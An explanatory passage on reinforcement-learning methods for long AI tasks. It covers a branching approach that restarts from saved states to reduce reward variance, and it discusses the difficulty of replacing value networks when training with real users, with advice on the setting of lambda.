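A rival method for long tasks, introduced in *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), needs no value network. It saves the state of the computer partway through a task, restarts several times from that point, and compares the outcomes. This removes the variance from everything before the restart. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time overall, but by the middle of the task its chance of success has become either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is then 0.25 from the beginning of the task and 0.09 from the middle.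 The paper reports success rates 3.6 to 6.1 points above GRPO and RLOO for the same amount of computation.

They contrast such tasks with preference training, where they say a prompt has no meaningful intermediate state. That claim is too strong, because a language model can resume from any partial response, as VinePPO does. A developer could also restart a simulated user from a saved state, but not a real user, so the value network is harder to replace when training with real users.

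The value network would still have to predict a person's final judgment from half a conversation, and learn to do so from few, noisy rewards. If its predictions are poor, relying on them heavily could do more harm than good. A cautious developer could therefore start with $\lambda = 1$, where a bad prediction adds noise but no bias. They could then lower $\lambda$ only if the predictions prove accurate when checked against continuations of the same conversations, sampled with a simulated user.
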